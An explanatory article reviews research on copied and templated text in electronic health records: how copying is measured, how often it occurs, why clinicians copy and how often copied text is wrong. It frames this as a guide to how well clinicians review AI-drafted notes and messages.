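# What copy-paste in electronic health records predicts about human review of AI drafts

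## How is a clinical note written, and what counts as an error in it?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians write, store and read a patient's notes, orders and results. On paper, clinicians had to write every sentence of a note, but in an EHR they can copy yesterday's note, let a template fill in the laboratory results, type a few new lines and sign. Since 2023, some hospitals have also offered their staff AI drafts, which are notes, summaries or messages that a language model writes for a clinician to review. With AI drafts, as with copied or templated text, the safeguard is that a clinician is supposed to read the text, correct what is wrong and take responsibility for the result.

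### Writers, readers and the signature

Much of a hospital record consists of progress notes, dated notes in which a clinician records a patient's current state, an assessment of it and a plan. At the two teaching hospitals described in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, bylaws require one every day. Most of the authors are residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise them. A technician or a human scribe may also enter part of a note on the clinician's behalf.

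The readers are a more mixed group, and a note can serve one reader's purpose well and another's badly. The doctor who takes over at night wants to know what is wrong with the patient and what to do if it gets worse. A specialist wants to know whether the team followed last week's advice. Insurers read notes to decide whether to pay, researchers mine them for data, and patients increasingly read their own. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a hospital's record to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe how the patient progressed and responded to treatment. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) points out that many clinicians and medical associations consider a note's main purpose to be a concise account of the patient's condition, the team's actions and the writer's thinking.

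The same US regulation requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it, usually with an electronic signature in an EHR. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest US public insurance programs, explains this requirement to hospital inspectors in *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009). The guidelines call for authors to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. A doctor may not authenticate an entry before the system can display it, and letting a deadline for objections pass does not count as signing. If state law or hospital policy requires a senior doctor to countersign a resident's note, the hospital's rules must cover the process.

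CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a document for Medicare claims reviewers, covers notes written by someone other than the treating clinician. A scribe who writes a note need not sign it. The treating clinician's signature affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided." This standard is looser than accuracy in every line, since a note can document a visit well enough for payment and still contain a false sentence.

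The English rules are more explicit for AI drafts. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible and accountable for the accuracy of whatever enters the record. The user must check every output soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and must correct inaccuracies before the text enters the record.

Under all of these rules, the signature covers the whole note, whether its sentences were pasted or typed. The signature is evidence of who accepted responsibility and when, but not of how closely that person read the note, whether they changed a draft (measured by the edit rate), or what share of the draft's errors they corrected (the catch rate).

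### Copied, templated and direct text

Epic, a widely used EHR, assigns every character in a note to one of 12 categories by its source. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier researchers in sorting these categories into three groups. Copied text is what a clinician pasted from elsewhere in the record or carried forward from an earlier note. Templated text is what the software inserted through a template or an automatic link to data (called a SmartLink in Epic). Direct text is what the author typed or dictated for that note.

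The groups differ in how current their text is. A link to the laboratory system inserts the values current when the clinician opens the note. A pasted paragraph is as old as the note it came from, whatever the new note's date. Templates also contain default wording, such as a complete normal physical examination, that the clinician is meant to amend. That wording predates the patient's visit, and Rule and colleagues warn that it can introduce examination findings that nobody observed.

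Grattan and colleagues used the origin data to highlight the copied text in each note, then masked the rest and checked only the copied text. Rule and colleagues counted the characters that clinicians had typed, copied or inserted by template, and separately counted how many came from the main author and how many from a technician or scribe. The data show how each character entered the note, but not whether the text is true. If a doctor retypes yesterday's sentence word for word, it counts as direct text.

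For years with no data on where the text came from, researchers compare the notes themselves. Rule and colleagues defined redundancy as the proportion of a note's words that appear in exactly the same order in the same author's previous note on that patient. A note can be highly redundant even if nobody pasted anything, for example when a template inserts an identical paragraph at every visit.

Sentences from a language model do not fit well into any of the three groups. The clinician did not select them from the chart or type them, and no template fixed their wording in advance.

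### What each kind of AI draft is drafted from

Three kinds of AI draft matter here. They differ in the input the model receives, which determines what a reviewer can check the draft against.

An ambient scribe is a product that records a consultation and drafts a note from it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides the process into stages. A microphone records the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it and may label who is speaking. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the required format, and the clinician reviews it. Each stage works only from the output of the previous one, so a misheard drug name can end up in the note. If the software attributes a sentence to the wrong speaker, the note can record the doctor's question about chest pain as the patient's complaint. The transcript also omits anything nobody says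 aloud, such as a rash the doctor sees but does not describe, a patient pointing to a shoulder, or the unspoken reason for not ordering a scan.

Some scribes also draw on the patient's record, which NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists among the possible inputs. The three commercial products in Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), *One note in three*, received only the consultation, but hospitals that integrate a scribe into their EHR often give it some of the record too.

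The reviewer of a scribe's note has the great advantage of having been in the room, but the independent evidence of what was said may not be kept. NHS England allows an organization to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool, and *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* reports that vendors differ in what they keep. After deletion, anyone who doubts the note can check it only against the participants' memories.

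A discharge summary tells a patient's next clinicians what happened in hospital and what should follow. Its facts are scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a single clinician who cannot have seen everything often has to assemble them. Epic's Drafted Hospital Course tool writes the narrative part of the summary. In the version that Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) examined in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the model received basic demographic data, the main problem, the problem list, coded clinical events and a chronological series of notes. It received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if a clinician had written them into a note.

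An earlier version of the tool put more steps between the chart and the draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model summarized each note and another combined those summaries by day, then wrote out the differences between consecutive days. The final draft came from the admission note's summary, the first day's summary and the list of daily differences. The hospital has since worked with Epic on drafts that cite the clinical notes behind each fact. A reviewer can follow a citation quickly, but the cited note may itself be wrong.

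The remaining kind is the drafted reply to a patient's message. Patients write through an online portal to ask questions, request refills or follow up on test results, and their messages go to the clinician's in-basket. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how drafting worked at Stanford. One model classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafted a reply using the message, the last clinic note and some chart data, such as age and allergies. The clinician could choose "start with draft" or "start blank reply."

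The model's inputs vary with the message and the hospital. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) studied a system at New York University that added recent test results to the model's instructions when a patient asked about laboratory work, and the list of active medications when a patient requested a refill. At the site studied in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the model had access to medications but not to clinic notes.

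This makes some sentences hard to interpret. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft reply to a patient with a painful elbow. The draft states that no test results are available and mentions an x-ray or physical therapy as possible next steps. Either the chart contains no results or the model did not receive them, and the clinician has to open the chart to find out which. Whether the elbow needs an x-ray is a matter of judgment that can't be settled by checking the chart.

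### Omission, commission and temporal error

A reviewer needs independent evidence, called a reference standard, to judge a note wrong. This evidence could be signed orders, a radiology report, the medication administration record (the log of drugs nurses gave) or a recording of the visit. Grattan and colleagues compared copied text with such evidence from the 24 hours before the author last revised the note, and sorted the discrepancies into three types.

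An omission is the absence of information that should be in the note. In one example, the medication record contained an order for the antibiotic ampicillin every four hours, but the plan did not mention it. A commission is a false statement, such as "continue heparin" (a drug against blood clots) when the medication record shows that the team had stopped it. A temporal error is a statement that was once true but no longer is. One note said that a patient's blood oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was about to stop the heart drug dobutamine, but the measurement had fallen and the team had restarted the drug since that sentence was first written.

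Commission and temporal errors can be hard to distinguish. Grattan and colleagues give another example, in which a note said "no new imaging," copied from a note two days old, even though the patient had since had two new x-ray studies. They classed it as a commission, but if the sentence was correct when first written, another reviewer could reasonably call it temporal. Omissions are hard to identify for a different reason. No note contains everything, so someone has to decide what a particular note needed, and the night doctor and the insurer might decide differently.

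The same definitions apply to AI drafts. A symptom the model invents is an error of commission, and an allergy the patient mentioned but that is missing from the draft is an error of omission.

### One patient, three days

A person or software creates an error by putting a false statement into the record for the first time, or by leaving out a fact when it first belonged there. Later notes may propagate the error by repeating the statement or the omission. Copying a false sentence propagates an existing error, but copying can also create a new one if the sentence was true when written and the facts have since changed.

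In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman enters the hospital on a Monday with pneumonia. A resident signs her progress note at noon each day.

| Day | What happens | What the signed note contains | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The resident hears crackles in the right lung. The patient needs 2 liters of oxygen a minute. | "Lungs clear" (template default, left unchanged). "Needs 2 liters of oxygen" (typed). | "Lungs clear": commission, created |
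| Tuesday | The crackles persist. The nurse stops the oxygen at 7 a.m. At 3 p.m. the team starts apixaban, a drug against clots, for a newly found irregular heartbeat. | Both of Monday's sentences, copied. | "Lungs clear": propagated. Oxygen: temporal error, created |
| Wednesday | The crackles persist. The patient breathes without extra oxygen and takes apixaban. | Tuesday's note, copied by a different resident, with no mention of apixaban. | Both earlier errors: propagated. Apixaban: omission, created |

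Omitting apixaban became an error only in Wednesday's note, because the resident signed Tuesday's note three hours before the team started the drug. An auditor who reviews the three notes separately will count six errors (one in the first, two in the second and three in the third), while one who traces each error to its origin will count three. Both counts are correct, but they would lead to different remedies.

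Wednesday's resident created only one of the note's three errors but has signed for all of them. Checking the chart would reveal two, since the medication record lists apixaban and the nursing observations show no oxygen. "Lungs clear" is harder to catch because no order or laboratory result contradicts it, and the only sure way to check is to listen to the patient's chest. After three days it also looks better supported than it is, because it appears in three signed notes by two doctors, although neither made the observation.

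If the patient goes home on Thursday and a model drafts the hospital course from these notes, its input will include the wrong examination finding and the outdated oxygen requirement. Apixaban may be missing from the input unless another note or a coded entry mentions it. If the draft states that the patient still needed oxygen on Wednesday and cites that day's note, a reviewer who follows the citation will find the same statement in the signed note.

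## How much of the record is copied or templated, and why do clinicians copy?

Published estimates of copying in EHRs range from 9% to more than 80%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals and decades, but much of it comes from how researchers measured copying. They have used two quite different methods to detect it, and some count the notes that contain any copied text while others count the share of text that is copied.

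### Two ways of measuring

One method of measuring copying uses Epic's record of where each character in a note came from. According to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*, the software logs this for every note written since an upgrade, but clinicians see it only if they choose to display it. Otherwise, pasted text looks the same as typed text.

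The other method, text alignment, measures redundancy by comparing a note with earlier ones on the same patient. Researchers can apply it to notes in any EHR, including those written before origin logs existed, but it misses text pasted from outside the notes it compares, such as from a radiology report.

An invented pair of notes shows how far apart the two methods can be. On Monday, a resident writes about a man with an infected leg: "Patient slept well. Lungs clear. Heart regular. Abdomen soft. Potassium 3.9. Sodium 138. Cellulitis is improving on cefazolin. Continue fluids." Tuesday's note has 20 words:

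| Tuesday's text | How it entered the note | Words | Words also in Monday's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient slept well. | Typed again | 3 | 3 |
| Lungs clear. Heart regular. Abdomen soft. | Template default | 6 | 6 |
| Potassium 4.2. Sodium 140. | Automatic link | 4 | 2 |
| Cellulitis is improving on cefazolin. | Pasted | 5 | 5 |
| Stop fluids. | Typed | 2 | 1 |

Sorted by origin, the note's words are 50% templated, 25% copied and 25% direct text. Real logs count characters, but this example counts words for simplicity. Measured by alignment, the note is 85% redundant because 17 of its 20 words recur in order. The only new words are the two laboratory values and "stop."

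The share of text counted as duplicated also depends on the matching rule. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) counted a word as duplicated only if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. In Tuesday's note, only the run from "Patient" to "Potassium" meets that rule, so 50% of the note counts as duplicated. The resident pasted none of those ten words. The resident did paste five other words, but the rule misses them because the text on either side has changed.

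Hammond and colleagues (2003) used an even stricter rule, according to Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) in *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*. Hammond's team looked for 40 identical words in a row, so they would have found no copying in a 20-word note. The measured overlap also depends on whether a program considers word order. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* gives two seven-word sentences that differ only in the position of "acute." They match completely if a program compares only the words used, but 73% if it aligns the sequences.

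Rule and colleagues applied both methods to outpatient notes at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). In 2018, the median note was 58.8% redundant. But in the origin data, clinicians had copied an average of only 14.7% of the text and typed 29.4%, while templates and links supplied the other 55.9%. Treating the redundancy figure as a copying rate would have overstated copying fourfold. In their statistical model, each additional percentage point of copied text was associated with 0.6 points more redundancy, and each point of templated text with 0.4 points more. The lower figure for templates makes sense because some of the text they insert is new data.

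### Estimates since 2003

Most of the studies come from large teaching hospitals. Wrenn and colleagues (2010) aligned inpatient notes at Columbia University. Wang, Khanna and Najafi used the origin log at the University of California, San Francisco, and reported the results in the conference abstract *How Original* and a journal letter (2017).

| Study | Notes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
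| Hammond and colleagues | 167,076 progress notes on 1,479 patients, Veterans Affairs | Run of 40 identical words | 9% of notes contained copied text |
| Wrenn and colleagues | 1,670 inpatient notes from 100 admissions | Alignment with earlier notes | 54% of text in progress notes was redundant, 78% in sign-out (handover) notes |
| *How Original* | 23,630 inpatient progress notes by 460 authors | Origin log | 50% copied, 33% templated, 18% typed |
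| Rule and colleagues | 2.7 million outpatient notes, 2009–2018 (redundancy measured in 1.1 million) | Alignment with the author's last note | Median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8% |
| *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* | 4,938 inpatient progress notes, 2016–2017 | Overlap with the previous day's note | Median similarity of 66% |
| Steinkamp and colleagues | 104 million notes of all types, 2015–2020 | Run of ten identical words | 50.1% of all words duplicated |
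| Grattan and colleagues | 60,127 intensive-care progress notes, 2017–2022 | Origin log | Copied share of residents' text rose from 42% to 56% |

The 9% from Hammond and colleagues is the outlier, at least partly because of their 40-word rule. Zhang and colleagues report that Weir and colleagues read 1,891 notes by hand in the same year at the Veterans Affairs system in Salt Lake City and found copied text in about 20%. Both figures are shares of notes, so they can't be compared with a share of text.

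The inpatient studies that measured text agree more closely, despite very different methods. They found that roughly half or more of an inpatient progress note repeats earlier text or is pasted. The journal letter by Wang, Khanna and Najafi revised the copied share slightly, to 46%, and left the typed share at 18%. *Writing Practices* could not trace the source of text, but attributed most of the similarity to copying because the heavily templated sections (allergies, medications and laboratory results) made up only 22% of the average note.

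Repetition also builds up during a hospital stay. Health Imaging's *JAMIA*, a news report on Wrenn's study, reports that progress notes became less distinctive as an admission went on. *Writing Practices* describes one way this happens. Doctors copy the previous day's assessment and plan, then add the new day's below it. In its sample, notes averaged 886 words, of which the assessment and plan took up about 500. In some notes that section exceeded 2,000 words.

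Measuring how much of the text adds new information is harder. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to find sentences with clinically relevant new information, using the judgments of four medical students as the standard. The students agreed on only 68% of sentences. In the notes of 500 transplant patients, the program classified 68% of inpatient sentences and 61% of outpatient sentences as adding nothing new. The share was about 75% in pediatric notes and 55% in surgical notes.

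The evidence of a rise over time is strongest for outpatient notes. Rule and colleagues found that the median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, while redundancy rose by 11 percentage points. Redundancy increased in primary care, pediatrics, surgery and other adult specialties, with the largest rise in surgery. Part of the growth in length came with newer staff. In 2018, a clinician who joined OHSU that year would be expected to write notes 26% longer than those of a similar colleague who had joined in 2005, a difference the researchers could not explain. Residents and fellows wrote longer notes than other clinicians, but their notes were 7 percentage points less redundant.

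Steinkamp and colleagues report a steeper rise, from 33.0% duplicated text in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of it may be an artifact. Their collection begins in January 2015, so a note written that spring had few earlier notes to match, while a 2020 note could have five years of them. The hospitals also replaced their inpatient EHR partway through the period. Rule's study is less affected by the first problem because it compares each note only with the author's previous one.

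Steinkamp and colleagues also traced duplicated text to the most recent earlier note that contained it. About 54% came from the same author and 46% from someone else, although shared templates may account for some of the 46%. Clinicians therefore often sign text that a colleague wrote.

### Residents, attendings and busy days

Grattan and colleagues also studied OHSU, looking at residents' notes in the medical intensive care unit. Over the whole period, the notes had a median length of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Between 2017 and 2022, the median grew by 21%. The copied share rose from 42% to 56%, while the templated share fell from 36% to 33% and direct text fell from 18% to 9%.

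Multiplying those shares by the median note lengths gives a rough estimate of 1,700 characters typed or dictated by residents per note in 2017 and 1,000 in 2022. So the share of direct text fell both because residents pasted more and because they wrote less.

In a sample of 173 residents' notes from 2022, every assessment and plan contained copied text, as did 76% of the physical examinations. In 18 notes, the entire examination came from another author. The log can list an intermediate author instead of the original one, so it shows whether text came from a colleague more reliably than it shows which colleague wrote it.

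Attendings' notes were much shorter, with a median of 1,922 characters, and their copied share stayed at 5%. Grattan and colleagues also report a copied share of 17% for all attending notes pooled, but don't explain the difference. A minority of long, heavily copied notes could account for it, since longer attending notes contained more copied text.

Senior doctors in this unit more likely copy less because residents do most of the documentation than because doctors copy less as they gain experience. Where senior doctors write full notes themselves, they copy nearly as much as residents do. In *How Original*, hospitalists (doctors who specialize in inpatient care) who directly cared for patients copied 47.9% of their text, compared with 51.4% for residents. *Prevalence of copied information by attendings and residents in critical care* (Thornton, Schold and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,068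 progress notes from another medical intensive care unit in 2009 and found substantial copying in 82% of residents' notes and 74% of attendings'.

Heavy workload is the usual explanation for copying, and Grattan and colleagues tested it among residents. They scored each day by how many notes a resident wrote, relative to that resident's own lightest and heaviest days. This avoids comparing a resident who always copies with one who never does. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the score and the makeup of the notes:

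| Share of the note | Correlation with daily workload |
|---|---|
| Copied text | 0.07 |
| Templated text | 0.23 |
| Direct text | −0.21 |

On busier days, residents typed a smaller share of each note, and templated text made up most of the difference. The copied share barely changed. These relationships are weak. Based on the squared correlations, workload accounts for about 5% of the variation in how notes rank by templated share and about half of 1% of the variation in how they rank by copied share. With so many notes, even a correlation of 0.07 is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence of importance here.

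The study also reports a correlation of 0.86 between workload and note length. That is surprisingly high for a single note, and may partly reflect the total text a resident wrote that day, which rises automatically with the number of notes.

These results suggest that residents copy by routine, on quiet days as well as busy ones. Workload may still matter. If the job is demanding enough on an ordinary day, residents may adopt copying as their standard method, and comparing one day with another would not reveal that. The researchers also could not account for how sick or complicated the patients were.

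### Why clinicians copy

An EHR typically requires a new document for each encounter and a separate one for each author. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to this design. Much of what clinicians need to know about a patient stays true from day to day, but few have time to read old notes. Copying the information into the newest note keeps it where they will see it.

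They argue that without copying, information would be scattered across the record. They measure scatter as the number of notes a clinician would have to read to find 500 words of new text. A telephone note averages 42 new words, so it would take about 12 of them. An inpatient admission note averages 798, so one is more than enough. Progress notes repeat a lot of text but keep information together, and a ban on copying could make that information harder to find.

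In support, the researchers note that doctors at every level, nurses and therapists all duplicate text, so individual carelessness is an unlikely cause. But copying would be just as common if people did it simply because it was easy, and word counts can't distinguish that explanation from theirs.

For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 people at OHSU in 2023, for an average of 48 minutes each. Most said that copying saved time, and one faculty member called it "a survival mechanism." Hospital staff also said that carrying a note forward helped one team member take over from another. Clinicians who followed patients with chronic illnesses relied on copying more than those in fields such as emergency medicine, who mostly see new patients. Some argued that copying improves accuracy for objective data, because pasting a radiologist's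 report avoids the mistakes of paraphrasing or dictating it.

Outside requirements also contributed to copying. Interviewees described notes that had to satisfy insurers, regulators and lawyers as well as colleagues, and one compared the result to a Wikipedia entry on the patient. Focus groups in *Writing Practices* help explain why clinicians keep old text even when nobody requires it. Residents used their notes to keep track of what remained to be done, service leaders valued them as a collective memory of the admission, and nurses preferred detailed notes. The hospitalists disagreed about whether a daily note should serve as that memory.

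Clinicians mostly learn to copy from one another, with little formal training, according to interviews by Corby and colleagues. Some residents encouraged medical students to start using the copy tools, while some faculty wanted students to write their own notes and learn to think through a case.

Every interviewee said copying could make notes less accurate, and some admitted forgetting to update text they had carried forward, especially in hectic settings. They also said that longer notes take longer to check and that clinicians have no paid time for checking them, so errors get through. One faculty member objected to signing a note without reviewing it thoroughly. Others called copying a "necessary evil," and Corby and colleagues interpret this conflict as a form of moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own standards under pressure.

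Survey results also suggest that clinicians know copying introduces errors and lowers the quality of notes. Grattan and colleagues cite Hudkins and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Corby's, as part of the evidence for this. Many clinicians still think the benefits outweigh the risks and do not want to lose the tool.

The interviews are limited evidence of why copying is so common. The interviewees volunteered after answering an earlier survey, and only two were residents or fellows, the group that writes most of the notes in OHSU's intensive care unit. OHSU was also considering restricting or banning copying at the time, which gave people who depended on it a reason to defend it. One faculty member said, "when I'm busier, I tend to copy/paste more," which fits poorly with the near-zero correlation among intensive-care residents. Both could be true, since the faculty member may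 work in a different setting, but people's accounts of their own habits can't replace the log data.

### Does copying save time?

The largest study of the question had mixed results. In *Physician Note Composition Patterns and Time on the EHR Across Specialty Types*, Rotenstein, Apathy and colleagues analyzed data on 215,207 US physicians who used Epic in outpatient practice between September 2020 and May 2021. They grouped the physicians by how they produced most of their text, then compared the time each group spent on notes per visit, adjusting for specialty, note length and visit billing level.

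| Main way of producing text | Minutes per visit on notes, compared with mainly templates |
|---|---|
| Dictation or transcription | 1.3 fewer |
| Copying | 2.4 more |
| Typing | 7.4 more |

Copying therefore looks slower than using templates but about five minutes faster than typing. Clinicians who say that copying saves time may be right if they would otherwise type the note from scratch. However, Grattan and colleagues conclude from the outpatient research as a whole that copying does not help clinicians finish their charts sooner and may be associated with more work after hours.

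These findings don't show what would happen if a given physician stopped copying. More than three quarters of the physicians who mainly copied were medical specialists, and they saw fewer patients a week than those who mainly used templates. Complicated patients could lead a doctor both to copy more and to spend longer on each note, and the adjustments may not fully remove that effect. Adjusting for note length could also hide time that copying adds, if copying makes notes longer and longer notes take more time.

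The measurements are even less useful for estimating time spent on review. Epic stops counting after five seconds without activity, so Rotenstein and colleagues warn that their figures may miss time spent reading. A physician who carefully reads a pasted paragraph without changing it may add only a few seconds to the recorded total, about the same as one who never reads it.

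## How often is copied or templated text wrong, and has it harmed patients?

Grattan and colleagues looked for errors in copied text in notes from the intensive care unit whose copying they had measured. They randomly selected 15 notes written by residents from each month of 2022, 180 in all. They excluded seven written on the day the patient left the unit, because they could not tell which team was responsible for any errors. A single reviewer checked the copied text in the other 173 notes against orders, medication records, test results and consultants' recommendations.

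### Errors in copied text

The reviewer found 521 errors, an average of three per note. At least one error appeared in 149 of the notes, or 86%.

| Errors in copied text | Number | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Type: omission | 320 | 61% |
| Type: commission | 143 | 28% |
| Type: temporal error | 58 | 11% |
| Place: assessment and plan | 450 | 86% |
| Place: review of imaging | 71 | 14% |

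Of the errors in the assessment and plan, 86 were in a daily safety checklist covering items such as feeding, sedation and clot prevention. Another 41 were about the ventilator, and 25 were about advice from consultants.

Errors in the plan are more worrying than errors in an old family history, because other clinicians act on the plan. But the plan is also the easiest section to check, because the hospital records drugs and orders elsewhere. The physical examination is much harder to check. Most of the examinations contained copied text, yet the reviewer recorded no errors in any of them, more likely because there was nothing to check the text against than because it was all correct. Grattan and colleagues say they could not verify some parts of the notes, such as the patient's own complaints, and think they probably undercounted errors.

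However, the count of omissions could be too high. The reviewer saw the copied text with the typed and templated text masked, so if a resident had pasted yesterday's plan and typed the new antibiotic underneath, the plan would appear to omit the drug. The published method does not describe how the reviewer avoided counting such cases. Grattan and colleagues also warn that they may have counted an error when a doctor placed an order shortly after signing the note. They did not rate severity, so a missing line in the checklist counts the same as a plan to continue a blood thinner that the team has stopped.

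The study also can't show whether copied text is less accurate than typed text, because the reviewer checked only copied text. A rough benchmark for comparing them can be calculated from the median note in the sample, which had 11,494 characters, about 55% of them copied and 8% typed or dictated. Three errors in about 6,300 copied characters is one for every 2,100. If residents made errors at the same rate when typing, the roughly 900 typed characters in each note would contain about 0.4 errors. Finding many more than that would be evidence that typing is riskier per character, while finding far fewer would be evidence that copying is. The calculation works better for false statements than for omissions, which have no length.

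Grattan and colleagues tested whether notes with a larger copied share had more errors. Only temporal errors increased (rank correlation 0.22), which makes sense because pasted text is older than the note it appears in. The relationship is weak and rests on only 58 errors. Temporal errors fell as the templated share (−0.19) or the direct share (−0.18) rose. Omissions and commissions had no detectable relationship with the makeup of the note, and longer notes did not have more errors in total. One reason may be that every note in the sample contained copied text, so the study had no notes without copying for comparison.

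An earlier review found about a third as many errors. In a 2003 Veterans Affairs study, Weir and colleagues found copied text in about 20% of notes, and those notes had an average of 1.01 copying errors each. Two raters independently read the notes from 60 randomly selected admissions, and also looked for inconsistent text, misplaced insertions and signature problems. When all of these were counted, 60% of patients had at least one error in their notes, and the average was 7.8 per patient.

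The threefold difference may partly reflect the patients and the review method, so it does not show that copying has become three times as dangerous. Intensive-care patients' conditions change quickly and they receive many drugs, so copied text is more likely to become wrong. Grattan's reviewer also compared each note with orders and medication records, which turns up many omissions. But Weir and colleagues found that the riskiest practice was to copy another clinician's note and then change it. That finding is relevant to Grattan's newer sample, in which 46% of the notes contained text from another author.

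### Templated text and what happened in the room

Researchers need evidence from the room where an examination took place to check how it was documented. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) sent observers to follow resident physicians in two emergency departments. They studied the physical examination and the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. Software often fills in text in both sections automatically. Doctors also had a financial reason to make these sections long, because CMS had tied payment to documentation since 1995.

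The doctors had agreed to a study of how they conducted histories and examinations, but did not know that the researchers would check their notes. When the researchers told them, three of the 12 doctors withdrew, leaving nine doctors and 180 encounters. Observers marked each examination maneuver on a checklist as it happened, and researchers listened to audio recordings to identify the symptoms discussed. Other checks covered only statements that implied a visible action. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies the use of a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not.

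| Section of the note | Body systems documented | Confirmed by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Review of systems, counting "all other systems negative" as all 14 systems | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Review of systems, ignoring that statement | 1,304 | 707 (54.2%) |
| Physical examination, verifiable entries only | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The typical note listed 14 systems in the review of systems, but the recording supported five. Both the resident and an attending physician signed each final note, so two people who could have removed the unsupported statements left them in.

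The doctors mostly performed the examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Among patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, they could not confirm 4 of 38 heart and lung examinations, compared with 22 of 26 ear, nose and throat examinations.

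A template that fills in normal findings for every region would produce this pattern if doctors examined the relevant region and left the rest of the default text alone. But Berdahl and colleagues could not distinguish automatically inserted text from what doctors typed or dictated, so they could not measure the error rate of templates. Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a subtle maneuver, and a doctor may have returned to a patient when no observer was there. The researchers tried to compensate by resolving ambiguous symptoms in the doctors' favor.

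Using a scribe made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries with a scribe and 52.8% without. The study was too small to detect modest differences. Scribes helped with nearly every note at one hospital and none at the other, so any other differences between the hospitals may also have affected the results.

To avoid relying on observers, Weiner and colleagues (2020) sent trained actors unannounced to doctors' offices to play patients and secretly record the visits. Eight actors played four cases, so the researchers knew in advance what each patient should say. According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), which summarizes the work, comparing the notes with recordings of 105 visits to 36 physicians revealed 455 missing findings and 181 false ones, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false statements per visit.

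Omissions therefore outnumbered false statements by about 2.5 to 1, close to the 2.2 to 1 ratio of omissions to commissions in Grattan's copied text. The similarity may be a coincidence, since each team decided for itself what a note should contain. Weiner's results cover the whole note, including anything the doctor typed, so they are a reason not to blame copying for every error in a note full of copied text. Clinicians also leave things out and record things that did not happen without copying.

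The 2024 article also reports its own study, which recorded 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians in Veterans Affairs primary care. The transcript was accurately reflected in 31 notes for issues that patients raised and in 21 for issues that clinicians raised. Most notes left out at least one aspect of the visit. These clinicians had graduated from medical school an average of 22 years earlier, so residents are not the only clinicians whose notes differ from what happened in the visit.

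### Errors that patients find

Patients can check a note against their memory of the visit and their knowledge of their medical history. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling. About 32% of those people rated the most serious mistake they found as somewhat serious, and another 10% rated it as very serious.

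This figure is the share of patients who had ever found a mistake, and the share of notes with an error could be quite different. Patients who read more notes had more chances to find one. Among people who had read four or more notes in the past year, 27% reported a mistake, compared with 9.9% of those who had read one. People who worked in health care were also more likely to report a mistake (30.9%), perhaps because they could recognize one. Only 21.7% of the people invited answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond.

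Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed errors, including wrong appointment details. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 (12.4%) had noticed errors. The researchers caution that some of these reports may reflect disagreement between patient and clinician.

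Bell and colleagues categorized 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common mistakes involved diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%) and medications or allergies (14.0%). Another 6.7% concerned the physical examination, including examinations that patients said never took place, and 6.7% concerned conversations described in the note that patients said never happened. In 23 cases (6.5%), the patient reported finding information about someone else.

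A chart audit like Grattan's would miss some of these mistakes. A pianist who had come in because of hand pain read in the note that they had reported none, and no laboratory result or order could have shown that this was wrong. But the survey can't show how such text got into the note. A doctor could have copied it, left it in from a template or misheard the patient.

### How long an error survives

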